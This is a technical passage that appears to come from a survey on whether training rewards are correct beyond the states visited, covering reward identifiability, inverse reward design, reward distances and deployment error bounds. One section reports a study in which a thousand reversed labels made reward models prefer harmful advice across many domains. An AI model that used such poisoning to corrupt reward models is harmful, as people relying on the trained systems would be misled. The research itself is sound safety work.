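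- People make systematic mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, a definition based on what they would say makes 28 correct. It would likewise make the evaluator right about the robot hand.
- What someone would answer is different from what they should answer, and only the second can make an answer correct.

David Lewis proposed that some rules are more natural than others, and that addition is a better candidate than quaddition because it has no exception built in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. For rewards, naturalness would help exclude a rule that rewards coins on the training levels and lava everywhere else. It would help much less in choosing between "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", because both are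 simple.

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we as a community say someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases. Critics reply that this relies on a standard for when to say it, and that following such a standard is itself following a rule. A machine learning team could similarly accept whichever extension of a reward its members agree on. That would let them work with a common R, but it would not show that the training data had already determined which extension was correct.

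If a developer defines R as whatever the code returns, faults included, running the code settles its value. Only the designer's intentions can settle the value of R\*, and a designer has thought about only finitely many cases. The two stronger senses of correctness therefore need an answer about R\* even when R is a program. In practice, designers usually face a milder problem than Kripke's, because they have to choose between a few ordinary readings and can decide which one they want. A CoinRun designer who had never considered levels with two coins could decide that either coin will do. But if the designer's earlier intentions didn't settle the matter, R\* had no definite value on those levels when the designer claimed that the reward was correct there.

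## What do correct training rewards reveal about the reward on other states?

Correct rewards on the visited states do not by themselves limit what the reward can be on other states. Inferring more requires an assumption, such as that the true reward is simple or that the designer wrote the training reward with particular situations in mind. Researchers who study reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from data, have worked out how precisely various kinds of data determine the reward function and how learned rewards behave in new situations.

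### What the data leave open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward R\* into data f(R\*). With unlimited data, a learning algorithm can find a reward R that would produce the same data, meaning f(R) = f(R\*). If many rewards would produce the same data, the true reward is only partially identifiable, which means it can be narrowed down to a set of candidates but no further with more data of the same kind. They describe each set by the transformations that turn one candidate into another.

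Masking is a transformation that lets the reward take any value on some steps. A training record leaves the unvisited steps masked, and even much richer data leave a mask. Suppose someone knew the exact return of every possible episode in an environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that this would determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, rewards of 2 and then 3 give the same return as rewards of 2.5 and then 2. This shaping is harmless in that environment. The other is a mask of the unreachable steps, where the reward can be anything because no possible episode contains them.

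A state can be reachable in training without ever being visited. At the fork, room B is reachable even in training runs where the agent never enters it, so the returns of all possible episodes would reveal its reward. A CoinRun level with a moved coin was not reachable in the original training, because the level generator always put the coin at the right-hand end. Longer training on the same levels could eventually include a visit to a state like room B, but never a level with a moved coin.

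An optimal agent's behaviour reveals much less than the returns do, even about reachable states. Suppose an expert at the fork always turns right, into room A, where the reward is 1. The reward in room B must then be less than 1, but it could be 0.9 or −1,000. If a door led from B to another room, C, the reward in C could be 100, as long as the reward in B was low enough to keep the total for that route below 1.

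An agent that makes mistakes is more informative. Skalse and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational agent, which prefers better actions but always has some chance of taking any action. Given unlimited time, it visits every reachable state, so its behaviour gives some information about the reward in all of them.

Mistakes also help when people compare pairs of episodes. In the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, a labeller prefers episode 2 to episode 1 with probability

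$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1) + \exp(\beta G_2)}$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliable the labeller is. With β = 1, a labeller who picks the better episode 73% of the time reveals that its return is higher by about 1. A labeller who never erred would pick it every time and reveal only the order. Even unlimited comparisons of whole episodes leave the reward free on unreachable steps.

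All of these are best cases, because they assume infinite data from exactly the process that the algorithm assumes. Skalse and colleagues concede that real datasets may be quite small and that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. With 50 comparisons from a labeller whose mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern, even the rewards on reachable steps stay uncertain.

The ambiguity is often harmless, though. It doesn't matter which candidate the algorithm picks if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. In a fixed environment, exact returns, noisy comparisons and expert behaviour all contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. The choice starts to matter when someone uses the reward in a different environment.

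### When the odds change

Suppose an action leads to state x or state y, each with probability 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 11 for x and −9 for y. Both average 1, so an agent that maximizes expected return values the action equally under either function, and an observer who sees only its behaviour can't tell the two apart. If the probabilities change, the two averages will differ.

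| Probability of x | Probability of y | Average with rewards (1, 1) | Average with rewards (11, −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −7 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Write τ₁(s, a) for the probabilities of the next state in the training environment and τ₂(s, a) for those in deployment. Take any true reward R₁, and for each state and action choose any number L(s, a). Then there is a reward R₂ that has the same averages as R₁ under τ₁ and also satisfies

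$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,S')\right] = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action where the two environments have different odds.

In the example, the proof reduces to two equations. A reward that gives u for x and v for y must satisfy 0.5u + 0.5v = 1 to match in training and 0.9u + 0.1v = L to average the chosen number L in deployment. When L is 9 the solution is (11, −9), and when L is 100 it is (124.75, −122.75). Two such equations always have a solution if the odds differ between training and deployment. Where the odds stay the same, so does the average, so the theorem matters most when the environments differ in many places.

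The theorem covers any data that depend on the reward only through each action's expected return, such as optimal policies and the behaviour of Boltzmann-rational agents. It does not cover exact returns or comparisons of episodes, because these show the outcomes x and y separately. It also does not cover a training record in which both outcomes occur, since the record would contain either two rewards of 1 or rewards of 11 and −9. If y never occurs in training, however, the record does not constrain its reward. If y then occurs 1% of the time in deployment, a reward of −1,000 for it would lower the action's average reward from 1 to about −9.

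The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, both outcomes get the same reward, so it is impossible to raise one while lowering the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that restricting rewards to this form helps only if the true reward has that form and the algorithm always returns a reward that does too.

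That paper also proves that after an arbitrarily small change in the odds, two candidate rewards can differ by the maximum possible on its measure. It gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and its other moves slip in the same way. A plain reward gives 1 for landing further right and −1 for landing further left. A twisted reward gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right averages 1 under both. If the floor stops being slippery, the plain reward favours going right and the twisted one favours going left.

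The discount factor causes the same difficulty. On a route with two steps, adding 90 to the first reward and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the return unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9, but raises it by 10 at a discount factor of 0.8.

These theorems show that bad candidates exist, not that a learning algorithm would choose them. The smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards must be to shift an action's average by a given amount. To move the average from 1 to 9 when the odds shift only from 50:50 to 51:49, the rewards would have to be 401 and −399. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, that shift in odds changes an action's average by at most 0.2. This could still reverse a choice between two nearly equal actions, but it couldn't make a terrible action look excellent. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards would probably choose (1, 1) over (11, −9),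 which would be the right choice if the true reward is simple.

Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If the action also averages 1 at odds of 90:10, (1, 1) is the only solution to the two equations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward learned from at least two experts carries over to any change in the odds if the experts share the same reward and act in sufficiently different environments. The environments need to differ enough because measurement errors distort the inferred reward more when the environments are similar. In the example, if someone measures the second average as 1.1 instead of 1, the inferred reward for x is 1.125 when the second environment's odds are 90:10, but 6 when they are 51:49.

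Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a condition under which data from a single expert are enough when the environment changes only slightly. Such a guarantee requires ruling out candidates such as (401, −399).

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All this work concerns a program that infers the reward from data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that inference is also needed when a designer writes the reward down, because the written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and that evidence concerns only the environment the designer wrote it for. They call inferring the intended reward from the written one inverse reward design.

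In their experiments, the reward for a route ξ is w · φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) is a list of the route's features, such as how many of its moves end on each terrain, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. Their model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- w̃ is the list of weights that the designer wrote, and w\* is the list that would express what the designer wants.
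- M̃ is the training environment.
- The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the routes that a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The bracket therefore measures how well the written reward works in training, by the designer's own standards.
- β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer writes weights at random, and at high values the designer almost always writes weights that work well in training.
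- The sign ∝ means that one must still divide by the total over all the weights the designer could have written.

Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible w\*, given the weights that the designer wrote.

The robot stays uncertain about the lava weight because, on a map without lava, that weight is always multiplied by zero. For example, a robot that goes straight to its target might end eight moves on the target and two on dirt. With the usual weights, the intended reward for that route is 8 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 + 0 × (lava weight), which is 8.2 whatever the lava weight is. The lava weight doesn't affect the reward for any other route on the map either. The robot can learn a good deal about dirt and grass from the written reward, but its beliefs about lava don't change, even if the written reward for lava is +100, as long as those beliefs didn't depend on the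 other weights.

The total is hard to compute because it requires planning a route for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they used a random sample of possible rewards. In the second, they found the robot's behaviour under the written reward on the training map, treated it as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and inferred the reward from those demonstrations. The second method works as an approximation because, in their model, the written reward matters only through the behaviour it produces in training.

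### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how many runs on the test maps entered a lava cell, both for robots that used inverse reward design and for robots that took the written reward literally.

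In two of the four conditions, the robot had sensors that identified terrain directly. One of these tested a missing penalty. Lava had a separate indicator, but the designer had never considered what weight to give it. The other condition used the two sets of sensors mentioned earlier, one of which mistook lava for grass and the other for the target.

The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward formula to examples of dirt, grass and target. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognize those three terrains and assigned a reward to each label.

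To act under uncertainty about the reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot sampled plausible sets of weights and chose the route with the best worst-case reward. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked substantially better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because no single sampled set of weights then had to assign low reward to every terrain. The robot also needed a reference point. An action whose features are all zero is worth exactly 0 under every set of weights, so a cautious planner picks it unless the alternative is better under all of them. But which action gets the zeros is usually an arbitrary choice of encoding. Measuring each route against the average features of the training route worked best.

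The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal ones, both when the penalty was missing and when the sensors disagreed. With the linear formula, results were about as good as with direct sensors, even though nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and it had a fair chance of labelling at least one as target.

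Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method. A robot that avoids whatever it is uncertain about will also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". It cannot tell gold from lava using its training data, since neither appeared there. The method also works only if the robot considers some reward close to the intended one. If the robot perceived terrain only as colour values, a linear formula probably could not express the intended reward.

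### Asking about options the robot would reject

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually have to ask the designer about its uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops a way for it to do so. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-booking program until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them because the program never wrongly picked one. The next time it chooses, it books a cheap overnight flight.

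Inverse reward design would learn only that the $7 flight was best. Mindermann and colleagues instead have the program offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, so that neither picks the $7 flight. The first picks a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, so the program infers that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions, each with a small random set of options, led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing the questions for their expected information worked even better and often recovered the true reward completely.

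These questions help with overnight flights because the program could have picked such flights in training, though it never did. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the flights were reachable but not visited. Lava is unreachable on a lava-free map, so two rewards that differ only about lava produce the same route there, and Alice would have no reason to choose one over the other. To learn about lava, the program would need a map with lava, or at least a question that mentions it.

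### Two kinds of caution

If nobody can be asked, the system has to choose while several rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set. Most existing methods, they point out, pick an arbitrary member and act as if it were the true reward, with no estimate of what a wrong pick would cost. They propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest:

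$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

Here 𝓡 is the feasible set, x is an option such as a policy, and 𝓛(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. In planning, the loss is the difference between the best possible return and the return of x. Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback. If this minimum is too high, the designer must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

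This can lead to the opposite of the Lavaland robot's behaviour, although it sounds much like that robot's caution. In the earlier map, lava blocks the straight route to the target. Suppose the only possible rewards for lava are −10, 0 and +100.

| Plan | Return if lava is −10 | Return if lava is 0 | Return if lava is +100 | Lowest return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour around the lava | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 893.7 |
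| Through the lava to the target | −1.9 | 8.1 | 108.1 | −1.9 | 792.0 |
| Into the lava to stay | −89.9 | 0.1 | 900.1 | −89.9 | 96.3 |

A robot that maximizes its lowest return takes the detour, but one that minimizes its largest loss drives into the lava and stays there, because it would lose so much by staying out if lava were worth +100. Without the +100 candidate, both robots take the detour, and their largest loss is only 1.7.

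The training maps can't rule out the +100 candidate, so someone has to rule it out on other grounds, such as common knowledge about lava. The choice of which rewards to consider possible can therefore matter more than the method for handling the uncertainty.

### How reward models extrapolate

A reward model always gives one candidate the highest score, and its scores for unfamiliar responses come from generalization. This matters during training as well as afterwards. As developers train a language model on these scores, its responses gradually change, but the reward model's data came from an earlier version of the language model.

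*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, because of this drift, the standard method may not reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data. The proposed correction gives more weight to human comparisons of responses that resemble what the current policy writes. Reweighting can make better use of existing comparisons but can't supply judgements about kinds of response that no rater saw.

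In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive bounds on the total error that include a separate term for this drift. The other terms come from the limited sample of prompts and responses, and from approximations in the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but the reward model would still have been trained on an older policy's responses.

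The responses scored in training count as visited states, so a reward model that extrapolates poorly can assign incorrect rewards to them even when every human judgement was right.

The way a reward model computes its score affects how it extrapolates, as does the choice of underlying language model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one compares the probability that the language model assigns to the response with the probability that a reference model assigns to it. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same comparisons, with the same loss function, starting from the same six language models.

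The implicit models were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language. On mathematics and code, they did as well as the explicit models or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a reliance on particular words. Raising an implicit model's reward for one response may leave its reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it. A test on paraphrases would therefore favour the explicit models, while a test on mathematics might favour the implicit ones, even though both learned from the same judgements.

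People's preferences can also differ from those in the training data. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well 24 leading reward models rank responses for users who want different things, with each request worded in several ways. The best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. Most earlier benchmarks apply the same preferences to everyone, so a model can do well on them and still be wrong about many users.

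Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show how far a narrow set of judgements can spread. They took two strong reward models, which their developers had trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained each further on just 1,000 comparisons from a single domain, either medical or financial advice. They reversed the labels in these 1,000 comparisons so that harmful advice counted as better than sound advice.

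Before this training, the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs. After training on reversed medical labels, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from seven other domains, including law, careers and home safety. With reversed financial labels, the figure was 97.3%. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, where the harmful answer scored higher in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell by only about 5 points.

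The judgements in one domain clearly influenced the reward in others, even though they did not logically constrain it. A reward model could have learned to prefer harmful medical advice and still prefer sound legal advice, but these models did not. This tendency to generalize broadly can help when the judgements are right, since developers rely on it whenever they train on a sample of cases and hope for good scores on the rest.

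Correct judgements didn't guarantee good generalization either. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers that were all sound, with the politer answer marked as better. After training, the model scored the harmful answer higher than the sound one in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero, and in 22.2% of the medical ones. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3.

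Puri and Prakash found a likely reason in the model's internal representations, which it compares with a fixed direction to produce a score. Before the extra training, the representations of sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart. Training on politeness reduced the angle to 4 degrees, nearly as much as training on harmful preferences did. The politeness labels made the two kinds of answer harder to tell apart in domains that the training never mentioned, but only the harmful labels tilted the representations so that harmful answers scored higher.

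## Can the two stronger senses be checked before deployment?

Correct rewards on visited states don't determine the rewards on other states without a further assumption, so checking either of the stronger senses requires something the training record doesn't contain. Checking all-state correctness requires a way to find R\* for every possible state. Checking deployment correctness requires a reliable judge of the designer's intent and a sample of the states the system will meet in use, and that sample is hard to get before deployment.

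### Comparing two written rewards

If a designer can write R\* as a program, checking all-state correctness means comparing R\* with the candidate reward function. On the lava maps the reward depends only on the terrain, so four comparisons are enough, and the one for lava shows that candidates B and C fail.

Listing every state soon becomes impractical. The tree-chopping world of Shah and colleagues is a 10 by 10 grid with up to ten trees, and there are more than a quadrillion ways to place the agent and the trees. But its reward program gives 1 for chopping a tree and 0 for anything else. If the designer wants exactly one point per chopped tree, a proof of correctness needs to cover only those two cases.

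A designer who can write R\* down could usually train on it directly. The comparison is still useful if R\* takes a lot of compute to evaluate, if developers want to train on a shaped version, or if researchers are testing a reward-learning method on a task where they already know R\*. For most other tasks, someone has to judge what the designer would want in states that nobody has seen. Such judgements can change with the wording of the question and the context in which people answer it, as the rating studies in an earlier section showed.

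### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Requiring equal values is stricter than most designers need, since shaping and positive scaling do no harm. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, ignores both. The calculation starts by adjusting the reward for each step from s to s′ by action a. Write m(s) for the average reward for going from s to a random state by a random action, and m̄ for the average of m over random states. The adjusted reward is

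$$\tilde{R}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

The extra terms cancel any shaping. For example, raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls such a measure a pseudometric, because it can be zero for two rewards with different values.

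On the lava maps, the adjustment subtracts the average reward. If the coverage distribution gives the four terrains equal weight, the distance from R\* is 0 for candidate A, 0.56 for B and almost 1 for C. If it leaves out lava, all three distances are 0. EPIC can summarize many differences in one number, but it can't supply the intended values. Someone has to enter −10 as the intended reward for lava to get the nonzero distances for B and C.

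Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that rewards can rarely be compared with the true reward, R\*, outside benchmarks. They suggest two substitutes. One is to query the true reward a limited number of times and infer a proxy from the answers. If the proxy is within ε of R\*, which still has to be shown, any other reward's distance from R\* is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε.

The other substitute is to train several reward models with different methods or data and see which ones agree. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached similar results. This agreement is weak evidence about lava if none of the models learned from data that included lava.

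*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage pairs states at random, so it evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the reward's values are inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about which states can follow which. This is only partly an improvement for checking all-state correctness, because the check can ignore inaccurate values on impossible steps but should detect them on steps that are possible but unfamiliar.

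*STARC* introduces a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Besides shaping and scaling, they ignore any change that leaves each action's average reward the same. In the earlier example with two equally likely outcomes, rewards of (1, 1) and (11, −9) therefore count as equivalent. A STARC distance d also limits how much return a policy can lose. If R rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

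$$G_{R^*}(\pi_1) - G_{R^*}(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi G_{R^*}(\pi) - \min_\pi G_{R^*}(\pi)\right) d(R^*, R)$$

where U is a constant for the environment. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound concerns the share of the available return that a policy loses. There is also a matching lower bound. If the distance is large, R prefers some policy to another that is much better under R\*.

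The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. Estimates for clearly different rewards were higher, up to 1.7 for the true reward with its sign reversed. Such estimates can rank candidates, but a developer couldn't use them to certify that one is correct.

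STARC distances also depend on the environment. If the odds of the two outcomes change to 90:10, (1, 1) and (11, −9) are no longer equivalent. The researchers don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because a developer can sample from whichever environment matters. That is reasonable for a simulator, but not for a deployment environment that nobody can sample from yet.

### Testing values with a few questions

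Brown and colleagues wanted a short test that a person could use on any robot to check whether every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. Developers could apply the same test to a training reward.

The test works by turning R\* into a list of inequalities. On the map where lava blocks the straight route, the detour has two fewer moves on the target than the drive through the lava, three more on dirt and one fewer on lava. A reward with weights w for the terrains therefore prefers the detour if

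$$-2\,w_{\text{target}} + 3\,w_{\text{dirt}} - w_{\text{lava}} > 0$$

The left side is 8.3 for candidate A, −1.7 for B and −101.7 for C, so one question about these two routes is enough to reject both faulty candidates. Brown and colleagues collect such inequalities for all choices between an optimal and a suboptimal action, then discard the redundant ones. In a grid world where an agent must reach a green cell without entering water, two questions were enough to verify any robot. The first was whether it would rather reach the green cell than visit more white cells, and the second was whether it preferred white cells to water.

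If the robot can report its reward for any state, a tester needs to ask no more questions than there are features. Asking about four well-chosen states would reveal all the terrain weights. Those weights determine the reward on every map made of the same terrains, so a finite test can establish the reward on infinitely many maps.

But this conclusion relies on strong assumptions. The tester must know R\*, the robot must act optimally for its own reward, and that reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester shares. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. If lava isn't one of the features, none of the test questions will cover it. They reply that the features can be complex and learned by a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a person tells them.

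A tester who can only watch the robot's actions can never be certain that it will always act well, because it might choose a good action in some state and a different one the next time. The tests are also less reliable when the tester can't write R\* down and the program must infer it from preferences. In a driving simulator, the best tests based on a simulated person's preferences were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

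Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can determine with two queries whether a robot is aligned, within a chosen tolerance, across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment, and each query must return the robot's entire policy. In the tree-chopping world, that policy would list actions for more than a quadrillion states.

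### Searching for wrongly rewarded states

One state where R clearly conflicts with the designer's intent is enough to refute all-state correctness, so developers can search for such a state without examining the rest. They often do this by training an agent on R and watching what it does, since the agent will tend to seek out states that R overvalues. Gleave and colleagues point out that this method can make a good reward look bad, because the learning algorithm may have failed to optimize it. Even if the agent behaves well, R may still be wrong about states the agent had no reason to visit.

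Work on harmful outputs shows how much a search can prove. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) looked for a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They treated the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, the small piece of text the model produces at each step. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

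Their algorithm uses directions in the model's internal representations to explore the branches most likely to turn harmful. These directions may be misleading, but they affect only where the algorithm looks. Each harmful branch it finds raises the lower bound on the probability of harm by the probability the model assigns to that branch. If a search finds two separate branches with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0004, the true probability of harm is at least 0.0014. If it finds none, the lower bound is zero, but the true probability could still be high. To rule out harm completely, the algorithm would have to cover the whole tree. With 50,000 possible tokens, 100-token answers alone have about 10^470 end points.

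Likewise, any error that a search finds in a reward is conclusive, but a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Both kinds of search also need a judge. Nazeri and colleagues assume access to an oracle that determines whether a text is harmful. In practice, the oracle might be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If the judge of a reward model is another model trained on the same comparisons, the two may share errors, which the search will miss.

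### What a thousand clean checks show

Deployment correctness is easier to check in one respect, because it tolerates errors on a small share δ of states. Developers can draw states at random from the deployment distribution, ask a judge about each and count the errors.

Medicine has a simple rule for the case where they find none. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains it to surgeons and credits it to the statistician Hanley. If the true error rate is r, the probability of n independent checks without an error is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

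$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million cases. Developers would need about three million clean checks to bring the limit down to one in a million. A tolerance of 1%, as in the lava example, requires 299.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also expect companies to use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval with 99% confidence, which gives a higher limit of about 0.53% for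 1,000 clean checks.

The rule assumes that the checks are independent and the judge is right. If the judge notices only half of all errors, 1,000 apparently clean checks allow an error rate of up to about 0.6%. If developers fix the errors they find, they need a fresh sample before applying the rule again, because they have fitted the reward to the old one.

A low error rate can still mean many errors in a widely used system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. With a billion queries, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish.

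Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of queries to forecast risk in deployment. Evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so the researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a curve to the estimates for the ten highest-risk queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

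This method goes beyond counting failures, but like the 3/n rule, it assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose a developer checks candidate C on 1,000 randomly chosen cells from lava-free maps and finds no errors. The rule then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on C's error rate, but that limit applies only to lava-free maps. On maps with 5% lava, C gets 5% of the cells wrong.

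Even a small change in settings can affect whether harmful answers appear. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Some differences are hard to foresee because they involve things that stayed the same throughout development. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when this usually meant booking restaurants. None of the situations its developers sampled would have included a pandemic, however many they sampled. The researchers list other fixed features, including the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries.

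### When deployment differs from the test

Developers may have checked a reward on many test states and also have a record of deployment states that nobody has judged. They might then hope to correct for the differences they can see between the two sets. Researchers have studied this situation for classifiers, with labels in place of the judge's verdicts. They call it domain adaptation, which means learning a predictor for a new setting from labelled examples of an old one.

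*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain every second point, all labelled 0, and deployment contains the points in between, all labelled 1. The two sets are spread along the line almost identically, no point changes its label, and each set has a simple rule that fits it perfectly. Yet the rule that best fits the training points gets nearly all the deployment points wrong.

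Ben-David and colleagues prove that no algorithm without labels from deployment is guaranteed to succeed under either of two natural pairs of assumptions. Both pairs include the assumption that each input keeps its label. The first adds that inputs have similar distributions in training and deployment, and the second adds that some simple predictor works well in both. In practice, developers need labels from deployment to confirm that such a predictor exists.

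Checking a reward only requires estimating how often an existing predictor is wrong, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is in general no easier than learning a new one. Even someone who knew the exact distributions of labeled training data and deployment inputs couldn't work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy unless their assumptions about the shift determined how deployment labels depend on the inputs.

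An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a judge finds that a reward model scored 10% of test answers wrongly. Of the wrongly scored answers, 80% are long, and of the rest, 20% are, so 26% of all test answers are long. In deployment, half of the answers are long.

- Under covariate shift, an answer of a given length is as likely to be wrongly scored as before. The expected error rate in deployment is then about 17%.
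- Under label shift, wrongly scored answers are as likely to be long as before, and so are correctly scored ones. More long answers must then mean more wrongly scored ones, and the error rate is 50%.

The test results and the lengths in deployment are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no estimation method works for every kind of shift. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. It then predicts that the deployment error rate will equal the share of new examples below that threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. It works well on many shifts that occur in practice, but they point out that it must fail on others.

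Later work reaches a similar conclusion about prediction sets, which are sets of possible labels meant to include the right one. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), useful guarantees for every class also require either labeled deployment examples or an assumption about how deployment labels depend on inputs.

A small trial release can supply such labels, and for many products it is probably the best check available. Jones and colleagues note that it deals with only part of the problem, because the way people use a system can change.

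### How the agent changes its own deployment

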